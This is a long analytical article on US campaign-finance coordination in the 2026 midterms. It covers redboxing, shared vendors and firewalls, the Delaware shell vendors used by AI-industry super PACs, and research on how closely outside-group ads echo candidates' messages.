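More than a dozen Democrats in the closest congressional races of 2026 posted redboxes, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Embrace ‘Redboxing’ Loophole in Hot Congressional Races*. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas, often criticised "billionaire mega-donors", but his website listed messages for outside groups, including his support for capping insulin costs and for "affordable prescription drugs from Canada". It also named San Antonio, Austin and Harlingen-McAllen as the most important places to advertise.

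Lone Star Rising PAC, a super PAC funded mainly by Reid Hoffman, the billionaire co-founder of LinkedIn, spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on an ad that used the same phrase about Canadian drugs. The ad ran in all three places and in several others, including Dallas and Houston. The super PAC seems to have taken the campaign's wording but chosen some of the locations itself.

In New Hampshire, Maura Sullivan's campaign wrote that any ad should mention her name in the first five seconds. VoteVets took 11 seconds to mention her, but its ad repeated details from her page, such as her waiting tables in college, and the phrase "new generation of leadership".

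NOTUS found far fewer Republican candidates using redboxes in these races. One was Scott Singer in Florida, whose campaign hid the link to its memo in a thin line at the bottom of its website. The NRCC used its own page to ask for ads on Toledo television, on streaming services and in mailboxes in particular Ohio counties. The DCCC had pages for more than a dozen races. Its spokeswoman said the pages were for the general public and complied with the law. Under the FEC's reading, a party that plans ads with its candidate in private may then publish what it has learned for super PACs to find.

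Five Democratic candidates took their pages down after NOTUS asked about them. This suggests they expected voters to dislike the pages, though it doesn't prove they thought the pages were illegal. Sean Cooksey, a Republican who voted to dismiss the Buttigieg complaint, defended redboxing as free speech and called Campaign Legal Center's objections "pearl-clutching".

None of the requests that NOTUS quotes is about AI, and neither of the super PACs whose ads it compares with a redbox belongs to the Leading the Future or Public First network. Hoffman has invested in AI companies, but the Texas ad was mostly about drug prices.

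A candidate's published position on AI isn't a redbox by itself. An AI-funded group can use it to decide whom to support, but voters can also use it to learn what the candidate thinks, and it contains nothing about audiences or airtime. A candidate's answers to a group's questionnaire aren't a redbox by themselves either, and the exception for policy questions protects them. The AI networks' ads in Utah and Texas didn't mention AI, so a redbox about health care or Donald Trump could be as useful to the networks as one about AI. Anyone looking for a link between redboxes and the networks' ads would need to compare archived campaign pages on any subject with the ads' dates and wording.

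### When the super PAC sends the message

Super PACs can also publish messages for candidates. Bailey calls this "reverse redboxing" and also applies the term to super PACs that take over work a campaign would normally do itself, such as polling, fundraising, travel and events.

One of his examples is JD Vance's 2022 Senate campaign in Ohio. The investor Peter Thiel gave $10 million to a super PAC called Protect Ohio Values in early 2021, before Vance had declared. The group published its polls and strategic advice on a public blog, which a rival's staff discovered only a few months before the primary.

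In February 2022 the super PAC posted a script for an ad it would "love to shoot" with Vance. He would talk to the camera about his mother's addiction, drugs coming over the border, and Joe Biden, and end by saying no child should have to grow up without a mother. The group added that, as a super PAC, it couldn't make such an ad. Seven weeks later Vance's campaign released one in which he talked to the camera about the same subjects, called the issue personal, and said no child should grow up an orphan.

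The campaign had an innocent explanation for some of the overlap. Responding to a complaint in JD Vance for Senate Inc.'s *MUR 8009* (2022), it pointed out that Trump had proposed labelling drug cartels as terrorist organisations two years before the super PAC's blog did, and that Vance had tweeted about the cartels himself. Vance had also written a well-known memoir about his family, so the campaign didn't need the super PAC to suggest an ad about his mother. The similar endings are harder to explain this way.

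Even if the campaign copied the script, the coordination test would not apply to the ad, because the campaign paid for it. If a super PAC gives a campaign its poll results, however, FEC rules normally treat them as a contribution, unless the group has already made them public without any arrangement with the campaign. A super PAC can therefore use a blog that hardly anyone reads to share research that it could not lawfully email to the campaign. The complaint also alleged that the campaign had received illegal contributions through a data firm, but the commissioners dismissed that allegation in the FEC's *MUR 8009 (Protect Ohio Values PAC, et al.) Factual and Legal Analysis*.

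Ron DeSantis's 2024 presidential campaign took the approach further. Never Back Down, a super PAC that began with $82.5 million he had raised for his campaign for governor, helped pay for his flights and organised voters in Iowa. Its consultants posted debate advice online, including an instruction to "take a sledgehammer" to his rival Vivek Ramaswamy. The group reported about $89 million in operating costs, compared with $38 million in independent expenditures. Publishing a message doesn't exempt spending on flights or staff, so the FEC's view of public requests can't settle the legal questions this kind of help raises.

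Bailey lists several signs of reverse redboxing: a super PAC works in only one race, starts shortly before the candidate declares, gets a large first gift from one source, and spends heavily on things other than ads. The main AI super PACs don't fit this pattern, since they worked in dozens of races and spent most of their money on ads. Building the Future spent only on the Senate race in South Carolina, but it started late in the campaign and its known spending was on ads. These signs would not reveal a simpler exchange, in which a group that works in many races publishes a poll or a script for one candidate to find.

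## Consultants and staff who work for both sides

Redboxes are public, so a campaign's opponents can read them too. A consultant who works for both the campaign and the super PAC can pass on the same information privately, even if no one at the campaign speaks to anyone at the super PAC.

Suppose Ellen Marsh's campaign and the AI-funded super PAC hire the same media buyer, a firm that chooses stations and books airtime. The firm drew up Marsh's schedule, so it knows she can't afford television until the middle of October. When the super PAC's director asks when to run a $400,000 ad, the firm recommends the first half of October, and may never tell the director why. A pollster who has seen the campaign's private surveys could similarly steer the super PAC towards undecided voters, and a former campaign manager could do the same from memory.

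### When a shared firm or former aide counts

Two of the conduct standards in the federal coordination test, on common vendors and former employees, deal with this problem. An ad meets the common-vendor standard if all of the following are true:

- The super PAC hired the firm to create, produce or distribute the ad.
- In the previous 120 days, the firm or one of its owners, officers or employees provided certain services to the candidate, the candidate's opponent or a party committee.
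- The firm used or passed on information that was material to the ad and did not come from a public source.

The Code of Federal Regulations lists nine services: media strategy, choosing audiences, polling, fundraising, developing the content of ads, producing ads, compiling lists of voters or donors, selecting staff and contractors, and political or media advice. The last is broad enough to cover almost any strategist, though a caterer or a landlord wouldn't count.

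Marsh's media buyer used what it knew about her schedule, so the ad meets the standard even though the firm told the super PAC nothing about her plans. The super PAC has made an illegal contribution, perhaps without realising it. Marsh's campaign isn't liable, because it only hired the firm.

The other standard covers anyone who worked for the campaign or a party as an employee or independent contractor in the previous 120 days and now pays for the ad or works for the group that does. Again, the person must have used or passed on material information that wasn't public.

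Until 2006 both standards covered work done at any time in the election cycle. According to its summary of the change, the FEC then shortened the period to 120 days from a person's last day of employment or a firm's last day providing any of the nine services. A campaign manager who left on 1 May 2026 could therefore have joined a super PAC and, by the start of September, used anything she remembered. The campaign's polls would have been out of date by then, but its research on the opponent or its plan to save money for October might still have been current.

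The FEC kept the 120-day limit when it revised its coordination rules in 2010 (Federal Register, 2010). Walther objected in *Walther Coordinated Communications Dissenting Statement* that the agency had never gathered the data to justify the limit, and argued that the appeals court's 2008 decision required a longer period. The limit has a practical purpose. Consultants move from client to client for work, and a restriction lasting a whole election cycle could keep someone who had spent a month on a House campaign out of related work for most of two years. This supports having some limit but doesn't explain why it should be 120 days.

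Hiring a candidate's consultant is legal by itself. A complaint has to show that information passed through the consultant, and the ad alone is rarely enough. Marsh's super PAC might have run its ad in early October because of a tip from its media buyer, or because most campaigns save their money for the end. The proof would be in the firm's emails, which normally come out only in an investigation.

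### Firewalls

A firm that works for both sides can protect itself and its clients with a firewall. The FEC created this safe harbor in the same rules that shortened the period to 120 days (Federal Register, 2006). The firm must design and carry out a policy that stops information passing between the people who work for the super PAC and those who work, or used to work, for the candidate, the opponent or a party. It must put the policy in writing and give it to every affected employee, consultant and client. The protection ends if specific information indicates that material facts about the campaign got through anyway.

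The regulation doesn't require the firm to publish its policy, file it with the FEC or let anyone inspect how it works. An outsider who doubts a firewall needs specific information about a leak, but that evidence would normally be inside the firm. For *Dual Agents*, a 2022 study for the watchdog group Public Citizen, Lincoln asked three prominent firms for the firewall policies they claimed to have, and none of them provided one.

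The Democratic firm GMMB told Lincoln that it and two related companies, Waterfront Strategies and Great American Media, had a strict firewall designed by lawyers and trained the relevant staff. It had earlier mentioned separate finances and password-protected areas of its computer network. These precautions are sensible, and a firm with large clients on both sides would lose a lot if a leak came out, but this account of them comes from the firm itself.

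Public records occasionally show one person handling business for both a campaign and an outside group. In 2016 Jon Ferrell, the chief financial officer of a Republican media firm in Alexandria, Virginia, signed two nearly identical forms for ads supporting Donald Trump, one for Trump's campaign and one for the National Rifle Association. The forms used different company names at the same address. Forms like these normally list stations and dates, so at least one person at the firm could see when and where both clients planned to advertise. But a finance chief may sign every form without discussing strategy with anyone.

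The NRA complaints that failed at the FEC for lack of a fourth vote centred on Ferrell's firm and several related firms at the same or neighbouring addresses. According to the lawsuit that followed, an NRA group hired one of these firms to make its ads in Montana's 2018 Senate race, and the Republican candidate, Matt Rosendale, hired another. The two firms shared some partners. Jon Tester's website also had a redbox targeting Rosendale, so both sides in that race faced questions about whether their outside support was independent.

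### How often firms serve both sides

Lincoln looked for shared firms in the payments that committees report to the FEC. He counted a case whenever a candidate or party committee and an outside group that could raise unlimited sums both paid the same firm for work on the same contest. He covered the congressional races of 2018 and 2020 and the 2020 presidential race. He treated companies that shared addresses, executives or registered agents as one firm.

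He found 210 cases involving 69 firms. In 145 of them the firm worked for the candidate's campaign, and in the other 65 it worked for a party committee and an outside group but not for the candidate. The firms received $1.4 billion for these contests, $771 million from campaigns and parties and $628 million from outside groups. GMMB and its related companies received $930 million of that total. In the 2020 Senate race in Iowa, for example, they received $35.7 million from the Democratic candidate, Theresa Greenfield, $25.9 million from her party's Senate committee and $36.3 million from Senate Majority PAC.

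The $1.4 billion is the total that passed through shared firms, not the amount of coordinated spending. Media buyers normally spend most of what they receive on airtime, so their fees were far smaller. Lincoln's definition of a common vendor is also looser than the FEC's, since it has no 120-day limit and doesn't require that any information was shared. Because two thirds of the money went to one group of companies, what the total shows about coordination depends heavily on whether GMMB's firewall works.

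The study also missed some cases. Trump's 2020 campaign and a related fundraising committee paid $774.8 million to American Made Media Consultants, which hired other firms that were not named in FEC reports. Joe Biden's campaign paid much of its money to a single firm that apparently used subcontractors. A super PAC can also report a payment as a general operating cost, without linking it to a particular race. New Republican, the super PAC that supported Rick Scott in 2018, reported $57,000 in payments to Scott's media firm and a related company this way, and Lincoln left this case out of his count.

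In one of his examples, from Ohio's 2018 Senate race, the Republican firm Majority Strategies worked for both the candidate James Renacci and a super PAC called MeToo Ohio. A reporter noticed that the super PAC's website shared an internet address with the firm's. Campaign Legal Center complained that the super PAC and Renacci's campaign had released ads on the same day, with a similar tone and excerpts from the same court documents. The firm said it had "all of the necessary legal firewalls in place".

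Gabriel Foy-Sutherland, who co-wrote the study of redboxes in the 2022 midterms, extended the work on vendors in his University of Chicago dissertation, *Three Essays on Electoral Dynamics and Campaign Strategy* (2025). He found that hundreds of congressional races between 2012 and 2022 involved redboxes, campaign footage posted for outside groups, or common vendors, far more than earlier work had suggested. Super PAC ads often closely followed the redbox instructions or used the footage. The evidence is stronger for redboxes and footage than for vendors, because anyone can compare an ad with public instructions, but outsiders can't see a media buyer's private advice. He also describes campaigns and outside groups as sharing consultants to pass on information, but payment records can't establish that motive.

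### A small and partisan market

Much of this overlap has an innocent explanation. Few firms can buy tens of millions of dollars of airtime in a few weeks, and most established ones work for only one party, so a Democratic Senate candidate, the party and the super PACs supporting her all have to choose from the same short list. The firms also have an ordinary commercial motive, since outside groups gave them what Axios' *Consulting firms double-dipping in political candidates rake in more than $1B* (2022) called a "huge new revenue stream".

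Suppose a party's candidates and allies can choose from ten good media buyers, and each picks one at random. If five outside groups buy ads in a race, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will pick the same firm as the candidate. The real market is more concentrated, so the chance is probably higher.

The size of the market can explain why a campaign and a super PAC share a firm, but the firm still knows what it has learned from each client. Market size also doesn't show whether a particular super PAC chose a firm for its skill or for its other client. A useful study would check whether a super PAC's ads fill gaps in the campaign's ad schedule more often when the two share a media buyer than in similar races where they don't.

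### Staff ties in the AI networks

Several leaders of the AI networks have backgrounds in campaigns, parties or other super PACs.

| Person | Role in an AI network | Other political work |
|---|---|---|
| Zac Moffatt | Co-leader of Leading the Future | Co-founder of Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm; digital director of Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign |
| Josh Vlasto | Co-leader of Leading the Future; treasurer of Think Big | Spokesman for Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC |
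| Nathan Leamer | Executive director of Build American AI | Former vice president at Targeted Victory |
| Jill Barclay | President of Build American AI | Former managing director at Targeted Victory |
| Brad Carson and Chris Stewart | Founders of Public First Action | Former members of Congress, one from each party |

Targeted Victory has often worked for both sides. According to Lincoln, it received $62.8 million in the 2018 and 2020 cycles for 11 contests in which a campaign or party and an outside group both paid it. If the firm worked for a House candidate in 2026 and helped make American Mission's ads in the same race less than 120 days later, it would need a firewall. American Mission's reports don't show whether this happened, because they attribute all its ads to one little-known company.

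Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* describes another tie. Stephen DeMaura, a vice president at Targeted Victory in 2022, is now deputy executive director of the Republican Party's Senate committee. His move doesn't meet the former-employee standard, which covers people who leave a campaign or party for an outside group, because he went from a consulting firm to the party. If he told Moffatt about the committee's plans and the super PACs relied on that information for an ad, their conversation would count as a substantial discussion, but nothing suggests he did.

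When Transformer asked about the nonprofits around Targeted Victory, Leamer attacked the publication's funders, saying they were on an "ideological crusade" against American leadership in AI. He didn't provide a list of donors to Build American AI.

On the other side, Carson and Stewart presumably still know many people in Congress and in their parties. Neither standard covers friendships or old jobs. The standards would apply to Carson or Stewart only if he or his firm had recently worked for a campaign or party.

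### The two Delaware companies

Journalists and watchdogs usually find shared vendors by comparing the names in a super PAC's spending reports with those in a campaign's. That comparison is nearly useless for Leading the Future's two main super PACs. Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC on 5 May 2026 that both had illegally hidden whom they were paying.

| | Think Big | American Mission |
|---|---|---|
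| Company that received the money | Lantern Production Consultants LLC | Summit Ridge Media Group LLC |
| Date registered in Delaware | 30 October 2025 | 30 October 2025 |
| Address | Rented mailbox in Sparks, Nevada | Mail centre in Reno, Nevada |
| Share of the super PAC's spending by late April | 96.8% | 94.4% |
| Payments by late April | $6.5 million | $4.1 million |
| Payments by late October | $21.3 million | $17.4 million |

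The October figures, which total $38.7 million, come from *The Intercept*'s analysis, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The payments continued after the complaint. A July filing by Leading the Future's Republican super PAC lists $48,952 to Summit Ridge for text messages in Wyoming.

Neither Lantern nor Summit Ridge had a website. Lantern had no other known client, and Summit Ridge had only one, American Mission Florida, a state committee that received $3 million from Leading the Future in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Yet Think Big reported paying Lantern for research, polling, television and digital ads, direct mail, text messages, print ads and several kinds of consulting. A new firm with no public presence is unlikely to have done all this itself. Campaign Legal Center concluded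 that both companies were shells that passed the money on to established firms.

The legal question is whether the super PACs had to name those firms. A political committee must report the recipient of any payments totalling more than $200 in a year. In a 1983 opinion to Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC said that a committee didn't have to list its media firm's subcontractors. But the FEC relied on Mondale's firm being separate from the campaign, having negotiated its contract at arm's length and expecting to have other clients.

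The FEC has acted against committees that used intermediaries in other ways. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in Louisiana, admitted paying for phone calls through his media firm so that his reports wouldn't name the company that made the calls. That company had ties to the white supremacist David Duke. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a consulting firm to pay an Iowa state senator for his support. Both cases ended in settlements.

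Leading the Future's super PACs could argue that their companies are general contractors, which hire specialists and manage the work. That argument would have some support at the FEC. When Campaign Legal Center complained about American Made Media Consultants and another Trump vendor, three Republican commissioners voted to dismiss the case. The commissioners said a committee must name the final recipient of a payment only if the first recipient is just a conduit. In its lawsuit over the dismissal, Campaign Legal Center (2022) warned that the decision would encourage future campaigns to hide their payments in the same way.

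There is strong circumstantial evidence that Lantern and Summit Ridge paid other firms. Whether those payments broke the law is less certain, because that depends on how much of the work the two companies did themselves. Their matching registration dates and lack of other clients make them look much less independent than Mondale's media firm, so the complaint seems to justify an investigation even under a fairly narrow reading of the rule. The FEC lacked the quorum to open one before the election.

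Leading the Future did not respond to *The Intercept*'s request for comment. It had earlier told *WIRED* that its tactics were legal.

The super PACs may have had reasons for secrecy unrelated to coordination. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that consultants may have wanted to avoid publicity for opposing AI regulation, or feared that politicians would punish them for joining an effort that helps both parties. The practice isn't unique to AI money. The Center for Public Integrity found that the largest vendor of Jeb Bush's super PAC in 2015 was a Delaware company with no apparent website or office. Campaign Legal Center has made similar complaints about Lead Left, a super PAC active in Democratic primaries, and Brandon Herrera, a House candidate in Texas.

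The complaint notes that incomplete reports make the common-vendor rule harder to enforce, though it doesn't accuse Think Big or American Mission of coordinating with anyone. Suppose Marsh's campaign reports paying a pollster, and the super PAC uses the same pollster but pays through a company like Lantern. A search like Lincoln's would find no match, because the super PAC's report lists the company instead of the pollster. So if a search of Think Big's or American Mission's payments finds no shared vendor, that is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

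The networks' nonprofits are even harder to check. Koltai notes that a 501(c)(4) group like Public First Action doesn't have to disclose its payments the way a super PAC does, and the same applies to Build American AI. None of the three complaints Campaign Legal Center describes involves Public First's super PACs, but that doesn't prove they share no consultants with the candidates they support.

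Researchers can get around this problem for television ads by checking forms on file with the Federal Communications Commission, which can list the agency that booked the airtime. Lincoln used them to identify a firm that was buying ads for Trump's 2020 campaign, even though the campaign had reported only one payment to it. Anyone could use the forms to look for the agencies that booked television ads for Think Big and American Mission, but the forms would not show who handled the groups' polling, mail or text messages.

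## Do independent ads repeat the candidate's message?

Payment records don't always show a shared consultant, so people who suspect coordination often look at the ads. If a super PAC's ads raise the same subjects as the candidate's, in the same terms, somebody may have passed the message along, though the overlap can also arise without any contact.

A super PAC may repeat a candidate's message whether or not it has learned what her campaign wants. If Ellen Marsh's campaign has already bought plenty of ads about the price of insulin, a super PAC that can't ask about her plans may buy more of the same and waste most of its money. *Buckley* led people to expect this kind of waste, so the repetition would be a sign that the ban on coordination works. But a super PAC that had copied Marsh's redbox, or taken a tip from her media buyer, might run exactly the same ads.

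Ads that differ from the candidate's are just as ambiguous.

| What the ads look like | Explanation without private contact | Explanation with private contact |
|---|---|---|
| The group repeats the candidate's subjects | Both have seen similar polls | The campaign passed on its message |
| The group covers subjects the candidate leaves out | The group noticed the gap, or its donors care about those subjects | The two divided up the subjects |
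| The group attacks while the candidate stays positive | Attack ads are easier to make without the candidate's help | The two agreed who would attack |

The political scientist Kenneth Miller uses "cooperation" for all the ways allies adjust to each other. In *The Division of Labor in Congressional Campaigns* (2017), he distinguishes parallel campaigning, where a group mirrors the candidate, from compensation, where it fills gaps in the candidate's campaign. Either can be legal, since a super PAC may watch a candidate's television ads and respond to them.

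### How closely the issues match

The political advertising scholars Franz, Fowler and Ridout have measured repetition most directly. *Fears that outside groups are hijacking election campaign agendas are unfounded* (2016) describes their study of television ads in the Senate races of 2008, 2010 and 2012. They divided the period from September to election day into two-week blocks and scored how closely each group's mix of issues matched that of the candidate it supported. A score of 0 meant the two had no issues in common, and 1 meant they gave every issue the same share of attention.

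The scores were low to moderate, so candidates and their allies were mostly talking about different things. Groups that cover many issues and have no members, including most super PACs, matched candidates more closely than single-issue membership groups did, and about as closely as the party committees did. Their share of outside groups' ads grew from about a quarter in 2008 to over 60 per cent in 2012. *Loose Cannons or Loyal Foot Soldiers* (2016), the journal article behind this summary, also reports closer matches among Republicans than among Democrats.

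They then looked for signs that one side was following the other. If groups routinely copied candidates, a candidate's ads in one three-day block should predict the group's ads in the next. The correlations were weak in both directions, and an advertiser's own recent ads predicted its next ones much better. This is good evidence against constant copying during the autumn. It is weaker evidence against the two sides having settled on a message in the summer, because both would then have used it from the start.

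Low overlap could also mean that allies had divided the issues between them. To test this, Miller used polls on which issues voters thought important, and which party they trusted on each, to estimate the mix of issues that would most help a typical candidate of each party. If groups were filling gaps, adding their ads to the candidate's should bring the mix closer to this ideal. The average match rose from 0.409 to 0.434 in 75 Senate campaigns and from 0.398 to 0.411 in 288 House campaigns.

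These improvements are small, though probably not due to chance, and they could occur without cooperation. If a candidate talks too much about health care and a group talks too much about taxes, their combined ads will be better balanced than either set alone. Democratic House candidates, on average, saw no improvement. Miller also warns that his ideal describes a generic candidate and ignores local conditions.

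A candidate may gain little from having a super PAC repeat the campaign's issues. Campaign strategists worry that their ads are less effective when allies talk about something else, but Franz, in *Interest Group Issue Appeals*, found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between issue overlap and results in Senate races from 2008 to 2014 and two presidential elections. Private information about timing, budgets and undecided voters could be more valuable, and comparing the issues in ads wouldn't show whether it had been shared.

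### Who spends and who attacks

Miller found stronger signs of a division of labour in money and tone. He sorted more than 566,000 payments from the 2010, 2012 and 2014 Senate elections to compare media spending by candidates, parties and groups across 187 campaigns. Among races that were about equally close, outside spenders, including the parties, spent about $1 million more when the candidate spent about $5 million less on media.

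But the pattern changed from election to election. It was too weak to distinguish from chance in 2010, clear in 2012, and reversed in 2014, when outsiders spent more on candidates who were already spending more. Miller thought the relationship might still be evolving. With data from only three elections, and a reversal in the last, it's hard to know what to expect in 2026.

Miller also found that parties and groups close to them compensated when candidates had less money, but issue-based groups showed no such tendency. His *Cooperative Media Spending in Senate Campaigns Post-Citizens United* classifies groups tied to an industry or a narrow policy goal as issue-based, which would presumably include both AI networks. If one of them consistently helped candidates who were short of money, it would be acting more like a party than like the issue groups in Miller's data. But candidates' finances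 are public, so it could do this without speaking to anyone. Miller saw no reason to think the spending patterns he found broke any rules.

To measure tone, Miller used records of 2.4 million airings of television ads in the 2010 and 2012 congressional elections. Candidates spent 40 to 58 per cent of their advertising attacking opponents, depending on the chamber and year. For parties and outside groups, the figure was 77 to 97 per cent. In Kentucky's 2010 Senate race, attacks made up 47 per cent of Rand Paul's own ads and 77 per cent of those run by his opponent, Jack Conway. When Miller included ads by their allies, the figure was about 85 per cent for both sides.

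The same pattern held more widely, with candidates running fewer attacks as their allies ran more relative to the candidates' own advertising. A one-standard-deviation increase in allied attacks went with a drop in the attack share of a candidate's ads of 8.3 percentage points for Senate candidates and 4 points for House candidates.

Part of this may come from how Miller measured support. He divided the allies' attacks by the candidate's total advertising, so a candidate who could afford few ads would tend to have a high ratio. Such a candidate might also spend their limited money on positive ads introducing themselves, whatever the allies did. Miller controlled for how close the race was and who was ahead, but not directly for the candidate's budget.

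Candidates have a good reason to want independent groups to run attack ads for them. Deborah Jordan Brooks and Michael Murov showed 1,500 American adults an attack ad about an invented candidate, naming the sponsor as either the candidate's opponent or an unknown group, or naming no sponsor. According to a summary from the journal's publisher, *Political ads by independent groups are not only common* (2012), the ad did similar damage to its target in every version. But viewers thought less of the opponent for sponsoring it, and this backlash was much weaker when the unknown group sponsored it. Brooks and Murov concluded that candidates had every reason to hope for an "unofficial division of labor".

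They also suggested that groups might run especially controversial ads, since voters can't punish them. Miller found evidence against this. About 30 per cent of candidates' attacks concerned the opponent's personal characteristics, compared with 9 per cent of issue-based groups' attacks in Senate races and 14 per cent in House races. He suggests this is because personal attacks require local knowledge, while a national group can reuse a policy attack in many districts.

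Campaigns can predict that a super PAC will attack without coordinating with it, because super PACs nearly always do. Miller checked whether candidates became more positive in the weeks after their allies' attacks aired and found no sign of it. He concluded that candidates planned around the attacks they expected. That conclusion is as consistent with candidates knowing how super PACs usually behave as it is with a private agreement.

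Some of the expectations came from direct contact, though. In 2014 Miller interviewed eight people with recent campaign experience, including campaign managers, super PAC leaders and a pollster. Several said that candidates and outside groups shared polls and strategic plans before the candidate formally filed with the FEC, when "the wall goes up". After that, each side could track the other's airtime through regular reports from media-buying firms. Both sides also expected their separate polls to give the same answers. One consultant compared the work to bridge, where a partner should "pick up on the signals about my cards based on my play".

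Two allies can run well-matched ads in October because they talked in the spring, even if they never spoke again. Someone who sees only the ads can't tell whether the two teams talked in the spring, spoke by phone in September, or drew on experience to reach the same conclusions separately.

All these studies are from a period when outside groups did less of the advertising. In 2010 and 2012, parties and groups together ran about a third of the ads in congressional races, except in the 2012 House races, where they ran over half. By early March 2026, groups alone accounted for more than 60 per cent of the $565 million spent on ads in that year's congressional races, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. Miller expected the simple split to break down as groups grew, because candidates whose allies outspend them can't supply all the positive ads. The AI networks' ads praising candidates such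 as Ben McAdams and Chris Gober are consistent with that prediction.

### Whether independent ads get in the candidate's way

If *Buckley* was right that uncoordinated spending is wasteful, it should be visibly less useful to candidates than coordinated spending. Baker, in *The Effectiveness of House Campaign Expenditures in an Age of Outside Spending*, goes further and argues that outside groups can hurt the candidates they support. Voters remember less of each ad when they see many, and may start to avoid ads. A group that can't talk to the campaign is also more likely to duplicate the campaign's ads or get facts wrong.

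An earlier estimate that Baker cites supports the Court's view of coordination. Between 1992 and 2012, an average of $78,600 in independent spending by a party after Labor Day was associated with a predicted gain of 0.1 per cent in a challenger's margin, compared with 9.9 per cent for the same sum in direct and coordinated support. Coordination alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, since parties may have given their direct help to the most promising challengers.

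In the newer study, Baker examined 711 non-incumbent House candidacies in 2012 and 2014. In 130 of them, news reports or watchdog groups had identified spending by groups with secret donors. Baker reports that campaigns in competitive races spent $62,000 more overall, and $70,000 more on advertising, when such groups were involved.

The uncertainty is much larger than these differences. Baker estimated how much more campaigns spent in competitive races, once for races with secret money and once for races without it, and compared the two estimates. The published standard errors imply a standard error of roughly $280,000 for the $62,000 difference and about $200,000 for the $70,000 difference, so either difference could easily be zero.

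Baker's claim that secret money made campaigns' own spending less effective also relies on a questionable interpretation. Baker measured the gap between each candidate's actual vote margin and the margin predicted from the campaign's spending. The gap was 9.4 units higher in races with secret money, which Baker took to mean that the gaps varied more. But the model estimates the average gap, and a higher value would normally mean that a candidate did better than the spending predicted.

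Baker also acknowledges that the data don't show how much secret money each race attracted or which candidate it helped. Reported independent spending in favour of a candidate had no clear effect either way. Clutter is still a plausible drawback of uncoordinated ads, but these figures don't establish that it harmed anyone.

### Subtracting the similarity that party explains

Candidates from the same party tend to campaign on the same few issues. By Miller's count, five issues made up 85 per cent of the issue content in 2010 ads for Republican congressional candidates and 61 per cent in ads for Democrats. A group supporting almost any Republican that year could have matched the candidate's issues fairly well by following the news, so an overlap score needs a baseline.

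Suppose a researcher works out how Marsh's campaign divided its advertising among issues, and does the same for the AI-funded super PAC's ads in her district. The researcher also looks at three candidates from Marsh's party running in similar districts without the super PAC's support.

| Issue | Super PAC | Marsh | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 40% | 30% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
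| Health care | 35% | 40% | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Jobs | 20% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Taxes | 5% | 0% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| The local harbour | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Similarity to the super PAC** | – | **0.85** | **0.85** | **0.80** | **0.75** |

A simple similarity score adds up the smaller of the two advertisers' shares for each issue. If *a* and *b* are the two sets of shares, the score is Σ min(*aᵢ*, *bᵢ*), which runs from 0 for no shared issues to 1 for identical shares. For Marsh and the super PAC, it is 30 + 35 + 20 + 0 + 0 = 85 per cent, or 0.85.

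Marsh's score looks less suspicious beside those of the other three candidates, which average 0.80, only 0.05 lower. Candidate A's ads match the super PAC's as closely as Marsh's do, though the super PAC is not involved in A's race. Most of the overlap comes from campaigning for the same party in the same year.

The researcher scored each of the three candidates separately and then averaged the scores. Averaging the candidates' shares first would have produced a baseline of 0.87, because averaging smooths out each candidate's peculiarities. Marsh would then have seemed less similar to the super PAC than an outsider.

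Now suppose Marsh had devoted half her advertising to a plan for dredging the harbour, 20 per cent each to prices and health care, and 10 per cent to jobs. The super PAC's ads were 35 per cent about crime, 30 per cent about the harbour, 20 per cent about health care, 10 per cent about prices and 5 per cent about taxes. Its score would be 0.60 with Marsh and 0.35 with each of the other candidates. The difference left to explain would be 0.25, five times as large as before, even though the raw score with Marsh is lower.

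Even then, the super PAC may have learned from its own poll that local voters care about the harbour. The researcher could check whether Marsh's opponent and the local newspapers had also raised the issue. An ad would be a stronger clue of coordination if it included a detail the campaign hadn't made public, or if it appeared just before the campaign announced its plan.

A low score doesn't show that a group acted independently, either. If Marsh's manager and the super PAC's director agreed that Marsh would talk about the harbour and the group would talk about crime, their score could be zero. The measure also treats two ads about health care as the same even if one defends a law and the other attacks it. The shares should reflect how many people could have seen each ad. Miller weighted every airing by the size of the television market and the time of day.

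Regulators have been reluctant to rely on similarity as evidence of coordination. Arizona's Citizens Clean Elections Commission dismissed a complaint about a candidate for governor and an outside group whose similar messages used the same spokesperson, according to the Brennan Center's *After Citizens United*. Similar ads alone don't meet the conduct part of the federal coordination test. They might still help justify an investigation, especially if they are much more alike than the party and the season would explain.

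### Ads that leave out AI

Koltai reviewed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates in the 2026 midterms, and found that the AI networks' ads often didn't mention AI. Public First paid for ads supporting candidates from both parties, as Leading the Future did with its ads for McAdams and Gober. In Texas, one of Public First's super PACs supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and another supported the Democrat Colin Allred. The networks' ads seemed to favour or oppose Trump depending on which voters they targeted.

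The contradictory messages suggest that both networks choose candidates for their positions on AI and then choose whatever message will win votes. Both describe AI policy as their purpose, and a network that praises one candidate for fighting MAGA and another for championing it can't be spending to promote a consistent view of Trump. Miller distinguishes a replacement strategy, which tries to change who sits in a legislature, from an access strategy, which tries to influence the people already there. An ad about MAGA is compatible with either, since a winner may also be grateful for the help.

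Both networks may have run ads that didn't mention AI simply because their strategists thought other subjects would move more votes. Fear of public opinion may also be part of the reason. Koltai notes that distrust of AI crosses party lines, so a group funded by AI investors has little to gain from raising the subject. That reason fits Public First less well, because it campaigns for stronger safeguards, which distrustful voters should like, and its super PACs also ran ads that left AI out.

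Donors to issue-based groups usually expect ads about their issue. Miller cites the Sierra Club, which attacked Senator Rob Portman over clean air in Ohio, where the environment was unlikely to decide the race. The AI networks' ads were unusually pragmatic by comparison. Their content resembled that of ads from the broad groups that Franz, Fowler and Ridout found to be closer to candidates' own agendas.

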